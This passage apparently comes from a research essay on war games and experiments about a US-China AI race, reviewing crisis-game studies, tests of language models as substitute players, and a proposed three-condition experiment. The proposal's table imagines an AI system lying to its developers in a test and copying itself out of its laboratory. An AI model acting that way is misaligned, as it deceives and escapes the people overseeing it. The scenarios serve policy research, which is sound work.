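That would fit the advice of Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider (2022), in *Wargaming for International Relations research*. They recommend war games for studying rare events and hard-to-observe decisions, and say games have the advantage that people behave more realistically in them than in surveys. In Tecott's summary of their view, researchers should use games more to explain why something happened than to predict what will happen.

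Players in Robot Insurgency said that the United States could not easily mobilise against China and work closely with it at the same time. Readers can check that argument without knowing how many groups made it or whether the players were typical. The facilitators' observation that states attacked because they feared permanent domination is useful as a warning, even though nobody can say how often this would happen.

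Lin-Greenberg and colleagues also define a war game as having human players, an immersive scenario, rules, and consequences that follow from the players' decisions. Robot Insurgency largely lacks such consequences because its second turn was written in advance. It can therefore show what people think they would need in a crisis, but not how they would react when a proposal failed.

Tecott thinks the advice against prediction goes too far. She argues that researchers who repeat a game many times and change only one thing should learn something about the probable effect of that change.

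### Experiments that change one fact at a time

In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth, Corso and colleagues ran a game of this kind with 214 national security experts in 48 teams. The teams advised the US president during a crisis near Taiwan, in which an American carrier group faced many small Chinese militia vessels. The researchers randomly varied what they told teams about the accuracy of a new AI-enabled weapon and how much training its crew had. In the next move, the weapon misfired and caused Chinese casualties. Teams then had to respond to China, which was randomly assigned to want either to escalate or to preserve the status quo.

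China's posture affected what the teams did, but the accuracy of the weapon and the training of its crew had no detectable effect. This fits the suspicion that officials in a crisis pay more attention to their rival than to the reliability of their own AI. The support is weak, though, because an inaccurate weapon is much less frightening than an AI that deceives its makers. The misfire was closer to a warning sign, but it happened to every team, so the experiment could not measure its effect.

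Even with 48 teams, split into two groups of 24, an experiment has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between the groups only if that difference is at least about 40 percentage points. Information about the weapon could therefore have changed a fair number of decisions without the researchers detecting the effect.

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, also used random assignment in a series of crisis games in early 2023. According to CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*, the players had at least ten years of national security experience. The games varied what players knew about a rival's use of AI, which is information about the rival's capability rather than evidence that an AI is dangerous.

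No published study appears to have varied the evidence of misalignment, with human or language-model players. The closest is *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, which varied the size of a known risk for 338 people. Unsafe development moved a player forward 1.5 steps instead of 1 and gave a larger immediate payoff, but it also raised the chance of a setback if that player won or tied. For a player who chose it in every round, that chance reached 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

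People in the 90 percent group chose unsafe development about as often as those in the 60 percent group. Their opponent's behaviour mattered more. In one of the statistical models, the odds that a player would choose unsafe development were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just done so, other things being equal. The researchers had registered the comparison between the two risk levels in advance but looked for the effect of the opponent's behaviour only afterwards, so that finding needs to be tested again.

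If governments behaved like the players in this experiment, they would slow down more when they saw a rival slow down than when an already serious danger came to look worse. But the setback in the experiment hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas a loss of control over AI would hurt both sides.

A much smaller experiment, *conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, had 42 participants from an online channel for LessWrong readers. About half of them first had to imagine being a US president who learns of a Chinese breakthrough in AI. Everyone then estimated the probability of four kinds of US-China cooperation. The results may indicate whether crisis stories make people more hopeful, but the participants were forecasting what governments would do, and the news was about Chinese progress rather than misalignment.

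### Language models as substitute players

Researchers could run thousands of games cheaply if language models played like people. Lamparth and colleagues tested this by giving three OpenAI models the same crisis as human teams. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the human teams did, but the newer GPT-4 and GPT-4o matched the teams on only 10 and 9. The models' simulated discussions had little real disagreement. A serious flaw in using a model as a substitute for a cabinet is that telling it that its players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to the result.

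Those models are now old, but *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) also found only moderate agreement between models' choices and people's. On a scale where 1 is complete agreement, it ranged from about 0.25 to 0.54 in the first round of the paper's geopolitical simulations and fell to about 0.16 to 0.33 in the second. This drop is a problem for studying a race, where the most important decisions come late. Models may still be useful for finding confusing instructions before people play.

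### The missing test

Theoretical predictions conflict about what evidence of misalignment would do. In the RAND model described earlier, a larger shared loss can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) predicts that a limited disaster would barely change a race in which the loser gets almost nothing, unless it led to new liability rules or an agreement to share the gains. Such a disaster could even speed up the race if each side thought its own AI was safer than its rival's.

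For example, a state might think that its own system has a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and its rival's has a 20 percent chance. If one of the two states is bound to build its system, going first reduces the expected loss by a tenth of the harm a catastrophe would do. The worse the state thinks the catastrophe would be, the more it expects to gain by going first.

An experiment could test these predictions by randomly assigning games to three conditions. In every game, separate teams would play Washington and Beijing, and both would receive the same news about an American system.

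| Condition | News during the race |
|---|---|
| No evidence | The system went offline for a day because of an ordinary software fault |
| Ambiguous evidence | The system lied to its developers in a test, and experts disagree about whether it would do so in use |
| Confirmed evidence | The system copied itself out of the laboratory, and American and Chinese experts agree that it acted on its own |

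In all three conditions, the briefing would say that the problem was now contained. Otherwise the teams might cooperate because they needed each other's help, as in Robot Insurgency, rather than because they had become more afraid of the race. The briefing would also describe the system as equally capable each time, so that the evidence of danger did not also change the teams' beliefs about the American lead. A later version could give the evidence only to Washington and let it decide whether to tell Beijing.

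People with experience of Chinese policy, preferably Chinese officials or scholars, should play Beijing. Chinese and American experts worked through scenarios together at the Dubai meeting in November 2025, which suggests that this is possible. The game should end at a random time to avoid a predictable rush in the last turn. Written rules should decide the results, and where they require judgement, the judges should not know which news the teams received.

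Each player would privately estimate the chance of losing control and the chance that the other side would pause, both before and after the news. This would separate teams that did not believe the evidence from teams that believed it and raced anyway. Each team would submit written orders every turn from the same list: continue, pause for a stated number of months, share information, admit inspectors, secretly break an agreement or attack. A pause would use up part of a team's lead. Players would earn real money according to the result, with much less for a catastrophe than for coming second.

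The researchers should decide in advance what counts as cooperation and count each game once, since the two teams in it react to each other. If 20 percent of games without evidence produced a mutual pause and 50 percent with confirmed evidence did, they would need about 39 games per condition to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. With three conditions, that is 117 games, or about 700 people with three on each team. If the rates were 10 and 60 percent, roughly 42 games in total would be enough, about as many as the Intelligence Rising study covered. RAND could probably organise either number, but finding enough players with government experience in both countries would be harder.
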